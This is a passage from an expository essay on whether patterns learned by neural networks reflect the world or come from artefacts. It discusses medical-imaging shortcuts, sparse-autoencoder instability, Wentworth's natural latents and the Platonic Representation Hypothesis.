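Non-robust features help classify new photographs, so they are not just noise. Buckner warns that they might still not be features of the things in the photographs. He proposes that some are *artefacts*, which are systematic and sometimes useful but come partly from the instrument or the processing method.

Lens flare, a familiar example, carries information about a light source's position and brightness, but most of its visible properties depend on the lens. Buckner's other examples include the Gibbs phenomenon, which occurs when engineers approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots by about 9% of the jump, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but hardly any lower. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the signal there.

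Some artefacts arise in the observer. While he lived in Germany, Buckner had visual migraines only when he cycled through one forest, probably because of sunlight flickering through the trees. The jagged shapes he saw were a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but they were not part of it. Nobody else could see them, whereas anyone can see lens flare in a photograph. Learners that share the same photographs can therefore agree about an artefact of the camera. The five architectures that Ilyas and colleagues tested all learned from one collection of images. Their agreement is unlikely to come from a quirk of a single network, but it could come from a quirk of the cameras or the file compression.

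Buckner is equally wary of dismissing a feature because people cannot see it. He connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" to mean green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet we expect emeralds to be green after that date too. W. V. Quine suggested that evolution gave people a sense of which similarities to trust. Buckner points out that this gives people some reason to rely on that sense, but does not show that patterns outside it will fail to hold in new cases.

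What people count as an artefact also depends on their purposes. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled his first *Star Trek* film with lens flares, so they are part of the intended image. A purpose can change whether the word "artefact" is appropriate, but not how a lens scatters light. Engineers have often traced an artefact to its source. For instance, early image generators produced faint checkerboards because of the step size of one operation in the network, and changing that operation reduced or removed them.

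### Signals that doctors cannot see

Medical images are a useful test because researchers can often check a model's answer against an independent record. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a model that clinicians trained on 84,743 photographs of the retina from the UK Biobank, a large health study. Clinicians knew of no clear difference between male and female retinas, but the model correctly identified the patient's sex in 86.5% of new photographs from the Biobank and 78.6% of 252 photographs from a separate eye centre. At the eye centre, accuracy was 85.4% for healthy eyes and 69.4% for eyes with disease of the fovea, the small area responsible for sharp central vision. This suggests the model relied partly on the fovea. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports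 success at the same task in patients with diabetic eye disease, and cites evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than chance.

Researchers often report such results as an AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen man than to a randomly chosen woman. Random guessing gives 0.5. A widely discussed model by Poplin and colleagues reached 0.97 in 2018, but Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated the result. The UK Biobank model later reached 0.93, so the evidence for the signal no longer depends on one group's work.

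Models can also predict sex from more than one kind of retinal image. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, compared photographs with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses reflected light to scan the layers of the retina. Their models reached an AUC of 0.80 with photographs and 0.90 with full OCT scans. An artefact of ordinary retinal cameras could not explain both results. However, the models may rely on different features, so the results are stronger evidence that men's and women's retinas differ than that both models found the same difference.

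*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) examines a more sensitive case. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* reports that models can identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and CT scans of several parts of the body, while radiologists perform at chance. The result holds on data from other sources. Blurring the images or adding noise weakens the signal without eliminating it, and the models still work on a photograph of a screen displaying the scan.

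Nobody knows the explanation, although differences between groups in health and disease severity may contribute. The result shows that something in the images correlates with self-reported race, which is a social and legal category, but not that this category is a biological kind. The correlation could come from patients' bodies, the way hospitals treat and image different patients, or both.

A model can also do well for reasons that have nothing to do with the patient's body. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models trained to find COVID-19 in chest X-rays did well on new X-rays from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Models trained on the other hospitals' X-rays had the same problem in reverse, even though those hospitals were all in one region. *Variable generalization performance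 of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) had already tested how well models carry over between three institutions, using 158,323 X-rays.

*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* suggests that if a hospital keeps a particular X-ray machine on its COVID-19 ward, a model that recognises the machine's signature can pick out the patients with COVID-19 without detecting any sign of disease. The signature is a real pattern, and anyone who knew it could use it to make predictions in that hospital. Treating it as a pattern in patients' lungs would be a mistake, and the predictions will fail once someone moves the machine.

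Medical images also contain the fragile, or non-robust, features that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment with random classes on five medical collections. A network trained only on non-robust features reached 59% accuracy on images of tissue, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. When tested on images altered by blurring, noise, compression and other changes, the networks trained only on non-robust features did barely better than chance on four of the five collections.

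Giving up these features lowered performance on the original tissue images, where networks trained to rely mainly on robust features scored 76%, compared with 89% for ordinary networks. The robust-feature networks did better on the corrupted images, scoring 46% against 25%. All the corruptions were artificial, so it is less clear how well the features would work on images from another hospital.

### Features that change with the random seed

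Learners can also disagree when they have the same architecture, data and training method. A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool that tries to split a network's internal activity into candidate features. It approximates the activity, a vector h, as

h ≈ Wz + b,

where each column of W is the direction of one feature and z states how strongly each feature is active. The vector z usually has many more entries than h, but only a few of them are non-zero at a time. Training begins from random values, which a number called the seed determines.

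*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differ only in their random seed. It counts a feature as shared if its direction is within about 46 degrees of its counterpart's in the other autoencoder (a cosine of at least 0.7). Two seeds shared only 30% of their features in a large autoencoder for the language model Llama 3 8B, and 42% in a smaller one for Pythia 160M. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and not a complete list of the features that the model really uses.

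Two autoencoders can fail this test even when they have found the same structure. Suppose one describes a three-dimensional region with the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the other uses (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No axis in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any axis in the other, so the autoencoders share no features by the 0.7 criterion, although both sets describe every point in the region exactly. If the data do not favour one set of axes, the seed may determine which set an autoencoder learns.

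Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that much of the disagreement is of this kind. They trained 96 autoencoders on the activity of GPT-2, an older language model. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Individual unstable features seldom matched across runs, but together they spanned much the same directions. In a simulation, the researchers placed 20 features in a plane within a 32-dimensional space. The autoencoders recovered structure resembling the plane, but any one feature found there reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The researchers acknowledge that the simulation shows how instability can arise, but not that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

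Most of the stable features disappeared when autoencoders were trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. An automatic method could still produce high-scoring descriptions of the features these autoencoders found. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a feature is more than a product of the autoencoder.

Reappearance is better evidence, but it can also come from the learner's design, because a more restrictive method can produce more agreement by capturing less of the data. For example, one older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it accounted for 83% of the variation in GPT-2's activity, compared with 89% for the main type.

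### Tests that do not need every observer

A pattern is *in the learner* if it disappears when someone trains the same kind of learner again. It is *in the dataset* if other learners can find it in the same data, but it disappears from data collected in a different way. It is *in the world*, in the sense used here, if it also persists in data collected differently. An X-ray machine's signature is also part of the world, but it is a pattern in the machine's output and not in lungs, so a claim about a pattern has to specify what the pattern is in.

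Testing a learner on new data helps show whether it has found a pattern in the data or an accident of training. If the claim extends beyond the original source, the new data should come from an independent one. A network could score highly on more photographs from the same collection by relying on an artefact they share.

Changing the instrument is a more demanding test. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* describes a model that predicts a lung-cancer biomarker from microscope slides. At one hospital system, the researchers scanned slides with machines from three manufacturers, and the AUC was 0.870, 0.877 and 0.884. The model is therefore unlikely to rely on marks left by a particular scanner. At two other institutions the AUC was 0.772 and 0.808, so something besides the scanner may still affect its performance.

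Interventions can help locate a pattern. Buckner points out that no treatment for migraine would change the forest, which shows that the jagged shapes were not part of it. But we cannot require that changing a pattern always changes the thing it indicates. A tail is a good sign of a dog, but cutting it off does not make the animal any less a dog. It is often more informative to change the suspected cause and see whether the pattern changes too, for example by X-raying the same patient on two machines. Buckner says that requiring successful intervention might be too strict for some sciences.

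A pattern should also be non-redundant. *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* reports that a model which seemed to predict testosterone from retinal images was predicting sex. Such a model can do well across the whole population because men have much more testosterone than women on average, even if it can't tell which men have more than others. Its predictions add no information for someone who already knows the patient's sex.

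Non-robust features might be partly redundant in the same way. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Mouton and colleagues' robust networks were less accurate, which suggests that non-robust features add some information, but training a network to withstand attacks may reduce its accuracy for other reasons.

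Finally, someone who has the pattern should be able to pass it on in a bounded number of bits. This requirement replaces the demand that every observer can find the pattern unaided. With the same photographs, software and starting network, a colleague could rebuild the UK Biobank model from the patients' recorded sex, which takes at most one bit per photograph, or 84,743 bits. If the sexes are equally common and errors are equally likely for both, each prediction at 86.5% accuracy saves about 0.43 bits, so the savings match the bits sent after about 200,000 new photographs. With a pseudorandom generator that uses a new secret seed for every string, each string would require sending another seed, so the total number of bits would grow without limit.

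| Case | New data | Change of instrument | Intervention | Non-redundant? | Bounded translation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Pass on images from the same source | Mostly fail on corrupted medical images | Altering them changes the network's answer, not the object | Probably in part | Yes, between networks that train with labels |
| Lens flare | Passes with the same lens | Fails, since another lens gives a different flare | Moving the lamp moves the flare | Not if the lamp is in view | Yes |
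| Sex in the retina | Passes at a second centre | Passes, though perhaps through different signs | Untested | Yes, relative to what clinicians can see | Yes |
| X-ray machine's signature | Fails at other hospitals | Fails | Moving the machine should move the signature | Not if the hospital records which machine it used | Yes |
| Unstable autoencoder features | Rarely reappear singly under a new seed, but their shared directions do | Depends on the type of autoencoder | Switching them off has little effect on the model's predictions | Little contribution singly | Yes, where only the choice of axes differs |

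Whether people can see a pattern predicts little about how it does on these tests. Lens flare is visible to anyone but does not persist when the lens is changed. Doctors cannot see a patient's sex in a retinal photograph, yet the signal has held up at a second centre, and sex is also detectable with a second instrument. The main uncertainty is what causes the difference, which researchers could investigate by altering or covering parts of the image, starting with the fovea.

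## Natural latents and agreement between different ontologies

Someone who wants to translate a pattern from one learner's terms into another's usually needs to know the details of the case, such as which pixels changed places. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, has looked for general conditions that guarantee a translation. This work grew out of his *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides into three claims:

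- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a summary with far fewer variables than the system itself contains all the information that is relevant far away.
- **Convergence.** Learners of many different designs find and use roughly the same summaries.
- **Human compatibility.** People use these summaries in everyday thought and language.

Evidence for one claim may not support the others. An engineer can predict what the rest of a gearbox will do by knowing only the angle a gear has turned through, even though the gear contains an enormous number of atoms. This supports abstractability, but it does not show that a neural network trained on films of gearboxes would represent the angle. The world could also contain good summaries that most learners find, while many human concepts, such as the weekend, depend on history and custom.

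Wentworth proposed testing abstractability by simulating a realistic system in detail and measuring how much information about one part reaches distant parts. If the resulting summaries looked like familiar objects, that would support human compatibility. To test convergence, he would train learners in simulated worlds whose summaries he already knew. He also hoped to prove theorems about which learners find which summaries. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* warned that such a theorem might need conditions on the learner's training objective and inductive bias.

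### Mediation and redundancy

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent uses a *latent*, a variable in its model that it does not observe directly, to explain how the parts are related. Their latents may be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses.

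Their answer is that her latent Λ must meet two conditions. *Mediation* means that X₁ and X₂ are independent of each other once someone knows Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

*Redundancy* means that someone could work out Λ from either part alone, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A *natural latent* meets both conditions. For example, suppose someone tosses a coin to choose red or blue, puts a card of that colour in each of two envelopes, and writes an independently chosen random number on each card. Anyone who opens either envelope learns the colour, and once they know it, the contents of one envelope give no further information about the other. The colour is therefore a natural latent over the two envelopes.

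Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas that has settled to a steady temperature. An observer can measure the temperature from any sizeable region of the gas, and given the temperature, the detailed motions of molecules in two well-separated regions are nearly independent.

### Why Bob's latent determines Alice's

Bob might use the colour too, or he could use a more detailed variable that also makes the envelopes independent, such as the colour together with the number on the first card. Alice's variable is a function of Bob's, because Bob's includes the colour.

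The same holds for any variable Bob might use, as long as it makes the parts independent. Once we know the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything we calculate from X₁ is independent of anything we calculate from X₂. But we can calculate Alice's latent from either, and the two answers always agree. Two independent quantities that always agree must be constant. If an answer has probability p, the chance that both calculations give it is p² because they are independent, and p because they agree, so p must be 0 or 1. Each value of Bob's latent therefore allows only one value of Alice's, which makes hers a function of his.

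The proof uses only the redundancy of Alice's latent and the mediation of Bob's. But unless Alice's latent also mediates, the result could be trivial. As a reader pointed out in the discussion of the forum version of *Natural Latents*, a constant is a function of every variable Bob could use, but it carries no information. If both agents have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so the two differ only in labelling, like Celsius and Fahrenheit.

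Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other mediating latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because once he knows what is in the first envelope, looking at it again cannot help him predict the second. He could equally use X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be possible to work it out from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

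A natural latent is therefore the smallest variable that makes the parts independent, in the sense that every other such variable determines it. It is also the largest variable that someone could work out from either part alone. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this is why many learners might use natural latents. A learner that must pass information through a narrow channel has a reason to send the smallest sufficient summary, and one that must cope with missing inputs has a reason to rely on what any single input reveals. They present this as an intuition that the theorem does not cover. The theorem shows that Bob's latent contains the information in Alice's, but he may never use that information separately.

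### When the conditions hold approximately

Exact natural latents are rare. Suppose the sender of one of Dennett's frames tosses a coin to decide whether the stripes begin with black or white, then adds 10% noise. Two dots in the same bar usually match, but every combination of colours sometimes occurs. The only thing someone could work out with certainty from either dot alone is a constant, and a constant does not make the dots independent, so they have no exact natural latent.

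Wentworth and Lorell measure how far each condition fails in bits. With two parts, the mediation error ε_med is the amount of information that X₁ and X₂ still share once someone knows Bob's latent. The redundancy error ε_red is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after someone sees only one part, taking whichever part leaves more. The theorem then becomes

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

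where the left-hand side is the average number of bits needed to specify Alice's latent for someone who already knows Bob's.

The three terms arise as follows. Suppose someone knows Bob's latent and then observes X₁. At most ε_red of uncertainty about Alice's latent can remain. Observing X₁ can remove only as much uncertainty as the information X₁ shares with Alice's latent, given Bob's. That shared information is at most ε_med + ε_red, because X₁ and X₂ share only ε_med given Bob's latent, and X₂ determines Alice's latent to within ε_red.

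### A coin flipped in two batches

Suppose Carol has a coin whose bias, meaning its chance of landing heads, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it in two batches of 1,000. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so the mediation error is zero. If the bias is near one half, the estimate from each batch has a standard error of about 0.016. With ten flips in each batch, the standard error is about 0.16, so the estimates could easily be 0.4 from one batch and 0.6 from the other.

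Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for a simpler variable, the median of a batch, which shows whether most of the flips were heads. With 1,000 flips in each batch, seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. As a rough check, they estimate that the medians are likely to disagree only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This has a probability of about 0.06, and the uncertainty is then about one bit.

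The same calculation is easy to do by hand for ten flips, if we ask whether a batch had more heads than tails.

| Flips in each batch | Standard error near one half | Redundancy error | Bound from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.058 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.52 bits | 1.04 bits |

With 1,000 flips, the theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias is nearly certain of the median, but with ten flips it guarantees nothing, because there was only about one bit of uncertainty to begin with. We can halve both bounds because the first batch determines its own median exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors is nonzero.

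The median is not a natural latent even with 1,000 flips, because the two batches share nearly four bits of information and the median accounts for less than one. Even someone who already knows that both batches are mostly heads would learn more about one by counting the other, since 900 heads in one batch predicts about 900 in the other.

The bias accounts for all the information the batches share, but nobody can determine its exact value from a batch. Whether a batch has 1,000 flips or a million, adding a second batch of the same size shrinks the standard error by a factor of √2, which adds about half a bit of information about the bias (log₂ √2 = ½). Estimates from larger batches match to more decimal places but still differ after that. Whether the bias counts as redundant therefore depends on how accurately someone wants to know it. A batch of 1,000 flips is almost always enough to estimate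 it to within 0.05, but a batch of ten usually isn't.

Wentworth and Lorell have also used a looser definition, called *stochastic*, for cases like this. It does not require either part to determine the latent, only that someone who has seen one part would learn little more about the latent from the other. They conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, there is also one that meets the stricter conditions about as well. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof that turned a stochastic latent into a strict one through a series of steps, each of which increased the error by a small multiple. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred and Jeremy reported that they had found a fatal flaw in one of the steps after about 20 hours of working through the proof. According to a note added to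 the original announcement, a new proof followed a year later.

### What the theorem assumes

Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they can disagree about everything else. Wentworth and Lorell hope their result will help scientists choose concepts that survive a change of theory. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory explains how those parts are related, the new theory's variables must determine any natural latent in the old one. But scientists often adopt a new theory because its predictions differ, as general relativity's did for the orbit of Mercury. The guarantee then covers only the observations on which the theories agree.

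The theorem still holds with small errors in mediation and redundancy, but Wentworth acknowledged in the discussion of *Natural Latents* that it can fail when predictions differ slightly. For example, suppose Alice thinks that two archives are probably empty, but sees a one-in-a-million chance that both contain the same random file of a million bits. Bob agrees about the chance but thinks the two files would be unrelated. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most one in a million.

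Alice's natural latent is the contents of the file, if there is one. Bob thinks the files are independent, so his latent only needs to record whether they exist. Given Bob's latent, Alice's is uncertain by one bit on average, because there is a one-in-a-million chance that a million bits are unknown. Exact agreement would have guaranteed no uncertainty. Wentworth says that a version of the theory based on program length avoids this problem.

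The theorem also takes the division into parts as given. Suppose two lamps are always both on or both off. If each lamp is a part, whether they are on is a natural latent. The two parts could instead be whether the first lamp is on and whether the lamps match, which together give the same information. The lamps always match, so these two parts share no information, and only a constant is a natural latent.

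The size of the parts also matters. A single dot in a striped frame with 10% noise is a poor guide to the colour of its bar, but if someone cuts a bar of 100 dots into an upper and a lower half, the majority colour in either half is wrong only about once in a trillion frames. Wentworth and Lorell similarly recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500, because the error bound gets worse as the number of parts grows.

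Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists. The function might be impractical to compute, for example if Bob stored the temperature of a gas in encrypted form. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that people would still have to find out which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world. In the discussion of the forum version, one of them warns that anyone who tries to apply the theory directly to language models is probably confused about the theory.

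### What the observer still decides

Before the theorem can apply, someone has to decide what to measure, how precisely, and how to divide it up. These choices are an obvious reason to call natural latents observer-relative, though it is less obvious that the latents depend on what an observer wants.

Someone who cares only about where one molecule of a gas will be in an hour still has no better summary of the gas than its pressure, volume and temperature. Collisions magnify any error in the starting positions so quickly that ordinary measurements reveal nothing about where the molecule will be, except that it will still be in the container. The three variables therefore summarise everything that those measurements reveal about the gas's later state.

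A device that tracked individual molecules very precisely could predict where one would go over a short enough time. The usual variables would then leave out something that the device's measurements revealed. So the natural latents of a gas depend on what an observer can measure and over what period. Once these are specified, the observer's interest in a variable can't make it natural.

An observer's interests can still affect which natural latents its ontology includes, because there are far more than any learner could track. The cells of one cat share a genome, which is nearly a natural latent over those cells. Over a large population of cats, the natural latent is closer to what the species has in common. A vet who treats one sick animal and a biologist who compares species could have ontologies that barely overlap, even if every variable in both is a natural latent. The theorem doesn't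 imply that either has a reason to learn the other's variables.

### Sensors, limits and goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that learners share abstractions almost entirely because the learners are similar. A learner with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept of blue, and somebody who has never come across a laptop will not have the concept of a laptop. A tarantula could be exposed to lectures on Bulgarian history without acquiring the concept of Bulgaria. If defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis excuse every such case, they end up claiming only that learners agree if they have similar sensors, surroundings, limits and goals, which in the extreme case means that identical learners learn the same things.

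The main example is a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. The grid starts in a random state, and a player can move a cursor and change the colour of the pixel under it. One player scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory could have a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels, but a short program would probably represent the top and bottom halves. Another player scores points for white pixels around the edge and black pixels in the central four-by-four square. That player would probably represent the edge and the centre, despite seeing the same grid and having the same memory limit.

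The game shows that learners form useful categories based on their goals. It is weaker evidence against natural latents, because a random grid has no interesting ones. Each pixel is independent of the others, so the two halves of the grid are independent even when the latent is a constant. One reader also pointed out that if both players shared a grid, each would have a reason to learn the other's categories to predict what the other would do.

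Wentworth accepts that learners need to have mostly the same environment, but he denies that they need similar sensors, limits or goals. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts once people built the right instruments. He says it would be evidence against the hypothesis if learners with fairly general abilities but different limits and goals failed to converge. According to him, a capable learner could manage without natural abstractions only by using a huge amount of computing or data, for instance to simulate everything in detail. If it used other shortcuts, it would make mistakes.

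The hypothesis is therefore testable only if researchers can decide whether a learner has general abilities without looking at its concepts. Otherwise they could dismiss any learner that failed to converge as not general enough. Wentworth also makes an easier-to-test prediction about more limited learners. He thinks each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions, and that a limited learner will use some of them and ignore others. If learners instead each used a slightly different variable, spread over a continuous range, that would count against his prediction.

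*Abstractions are not Natural* also suggests several ways to repair the hypothesis. Researchers could measure how different two goals have to be before learners' concepts diverge, and claim only that strange concepts require very contrived goals. They could also claim that the world has an objective set of good abstractions, but not that most learners will find it. General relativity may be the right account of gravity, but an agent with no interest in gravity will never discover it. This second repair separates abstractability from convergence. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem fits well with it, because the theorem shows which variables would translate but not that anyone will learn them.

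### Temperature and the limits of physics

Because temperature is the standard example of a natural latent, some critics have examined how well physics supports the example. Molecules' positions and speeds vary continuously, so physicists count the possible arrangements by dividing them into small cells. One difficulty is that classical mechanics does not determine how small the cells should be, and the entropy of a gas depends on this choice. The choice does not affect temperature as long as the cells are small, because shrinking them adds the same amount to the entropy at every energy, and temperature depends only on how quickly entropy rises with energy.

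Temperature also has no single microscopic counterpart. In an ideal gas it is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but thermal radiation has a temperature and contains no molecules. This is a problem for defining temperature as one microscopic property, but less of a problem for natural latents, which only require the right statistical relation between parts. If a hot box contains both gas and radiation, a physicist could work out the temperature from either one, as redundancy requires.

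Combining scales is harder when finer data require new variables as well as more precise values for the old ones. Sunlight makes bright lines on the bottom of a swimming pool where the ripples focus it. Ray optics predicts infinite brightness along these lines, while wave optics predicts a finite brightness, with fine fringes whose spacing depends on the wavelength. The overall shape of the lines still follows the rays, so physicists use both theories to describe the pattern. A learner with coarse images could have an excellent ontology of rays that left out the fringes completely, and it would need new variables to describe them if it were given finer images.

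The theorem does not exclude this, because it compares agents who make the same predictions about the same observables. It gives no reason to think that learners who study the world at different scales will arrive at a single ontology. That conclusion would require evidence that the summaries for different scales fit together.

### Convergent evolution

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, published in May 2026, proposes that learners come to share concepts when they face similar pressures in similar environments, much as sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors. All three had to swim fast without wasting energy, and water resists them in the same way. The paper's author expects shared concepts to be less universal than Wentworth does. The shark's shape depends on having a spine, and squid and octopuses, which have none, became successful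 predators with quite different bodies.

All computation uses energy, so every learner has a reason to save bits. An atom-by-atom description of an apple needs about 10²⁵ numbers, but the apple's position and momentum are often enough to predict where it will go. The post therefore predicts that aliens would have arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. They would probably share our concepts of things such as liquids and containers if they lived at a similar scale, but would need to study human life to acquire concepts such as money and promises.

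The post's main evidence that agreement can be fragile comes from adversarial examples, such as a barely altered apple that an ordinary image classifier labels a toaster. Fort and a colleague trained classifiers on several versions of each image at different resolutions. These were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. To turn a cloud into a mountain, for example, the attack added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow. The post concludes that networks can learn concepts of mountains and elephants like ours from photographs on the internet, but that this depends on giving them a way to compare scales.

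A reader who works on natural abstractions replied that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, are close to universal. If learners had to share more than these pressures, the hypothesis would be weaker and less interesting. The classifiers suggest that they may have to, since ordinary classifiers also predict labels well and learn with limited memory and computing. However, the experiment compares only image classifiers, and a network that had to predict how objects move and break might not need the extra help with resolution.

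In another exchange, a reader objected that whether things form a cluster depends on how we measure the distance between them. Colours that are close together when described by their amounts of red, green and blue may be far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. If there is no natural measure of distance, there may be no natural clusters. The reply was that work on natural abstractions uses information theory, which does not need distances. Even if someone distorted a plot of points drawn from two overlapping groups until no clusters were visible, the best short description of the points would still mention two groups.

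This reply is right about the mathematics, but only for distortions within each part. Mixing the parts can remove a natural latent, as in the example of the two lamps. Even a distortion within one part can make the groups much harder for a particular learner to find, as scrambling the pixels did for convolutional networks.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* treats natural latents as one source of convergence, and holds that most of the evidence for natural abstractions fits its more modest hypothesis equally well. This seems right for agreement between similar learners, which both hypotheses predict. They differ about what happens when someone changes the architecture or the training pressure, or searches for inputs on which two learners disagree.

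Wentworth and Lorell's theorem offers little protection against such a search, because its error terms are averages. Suppose Bob's latent gives the wrong answer about whether Alice would see an apple in one image out of a billion. The average uncertainty is then about 0.00000003 bits, and the translation looks nearly perfect. But anyone who can deliberately change images and test many of them may find a wrong answer very quickly. The post raises the same worry about moral concepts. An AI system's idea of goodness could agree with ours in almost every ordinary case, but differ from ours once the system used it to choose among a vast number of unusual plans.

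## Whether different models converge on the same representations

The theorem about natural latents gives conditions under which one learner's variable determines another's. One can also give the same items to separately trained networks and measure how similar their representations are.

The best-known claim to come out of such comparisons is from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as text and images) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects on a wall. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of one world, and a good enough model of either ends up as a model of that world.

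The hypothesis is that models' representations are becoming more alike and that they are also getting closer to reality. The first part could be true without the second, for instance if the models all picked up the same errors from the internet.

### Counting shared neighbours

Nobody can compare two networks' vectors number by number. One network might use 768 numbers for a picture and another 4,096 for its caption, and the fifth number in one has no particular relation to the fifth in the other. Researchers therefore compare which items each network places close together. To measure *neighbour overlap*, they

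1. collect n items, such as photographs with captions;
2. give the photographs to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and record a vector for each;
3. list, for each item in each model, the k items with the closest vectors; and
4. count the items that appear on both lists, divide by k, and average over all items.

If each model lists an item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 items, two unrelated models share 10/999 of their lists on average, or about 1%. A score of 0.2 means that two models share two neighbours in ten, which is about 20 times chance, but differ on the other eight.

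Comparing ten nearest neighbours is a much stricter test in a collection of 100,000 items than in one of 1,000, because ten items are 0.01% of the larger collection and 1% of the smaller. Suppose two models agree perfectly about which photographs show dogs, but one arranges dogs by pose and the other by breed, and pose and breed are unrelated. In a collection of 1,000 items with eleven dogs, each dog's ten nearest neighbours are the other ten dogs in both models, so the score for dogs is 1. In a collection of 100,000 items with 1,100 dogs, each dog's ten nearest neighbours are drawn from the 1,099 other dogs, and the two models' lists have less than 1% in common on average. The score falls even though neither model has changed, and it would return to 1 if the researchers lengthened the lists to 1,099 neighbours.

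Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models by measuring how much they agreed on which ten images were most similar to each image in a set of 1,000 photographs of places. They also tested the models on 19 classification tasks. Models that did well on many of the tasks represented the photographs more similarly to one another than weaker models did.

Huh and colleagues then compared language models with vision models on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. They did not know which layers would match, so they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours tended to overlap with those of vision models. The overlap reached only 0.16, meaning that the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. They left open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement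 with major differences still to explain. More detailed captions raised the scores, which suggests that part of the gap comes from what short captions leave out.

### The argument for a common endpoint

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. They imagine a world made of separate events, which a camera records as pictures and a writer records as sentences. A *contrastive* learner receives pairs of observations and learns to distinguish those that occurred close together in time from those paired at random. It does this best if the inner product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) equals, up to a constant,

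log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. This quantity is the *pointwise mutual information*. If rain and umbrellas occur together four times as often as they would by chance, it is log 4. If each event has exactly one picture and one sentence, two pictures occur together just as often as the matching sentences. A vision model and a language model would then learn the same table of similarities, although neither had received the other's data.

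The argument needs ideal training and unlimited data, but its one-to-one assumption is the hardest to accept. The caption "A dog on a beach" fits countless photographs, and Huh and colleagues themselves mention the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to match to any photograph. They suggest that when two kinds of data carry different information, the shared information limits how similar the representations can become. They tested the idea on colours, using how often colours occur together in either photographs or text, and recovered roughly the arrangement that people perceive.

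*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations of different modalities align, but objects that it is unclear what they converge on. A probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations cannot literally converge on it. They could converge on the table of similarities, which is a definite enough target. But that table records which things occur together in the data, and we would need a further argument to show that this amounts to a model of reality.

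### Comparing whole tables

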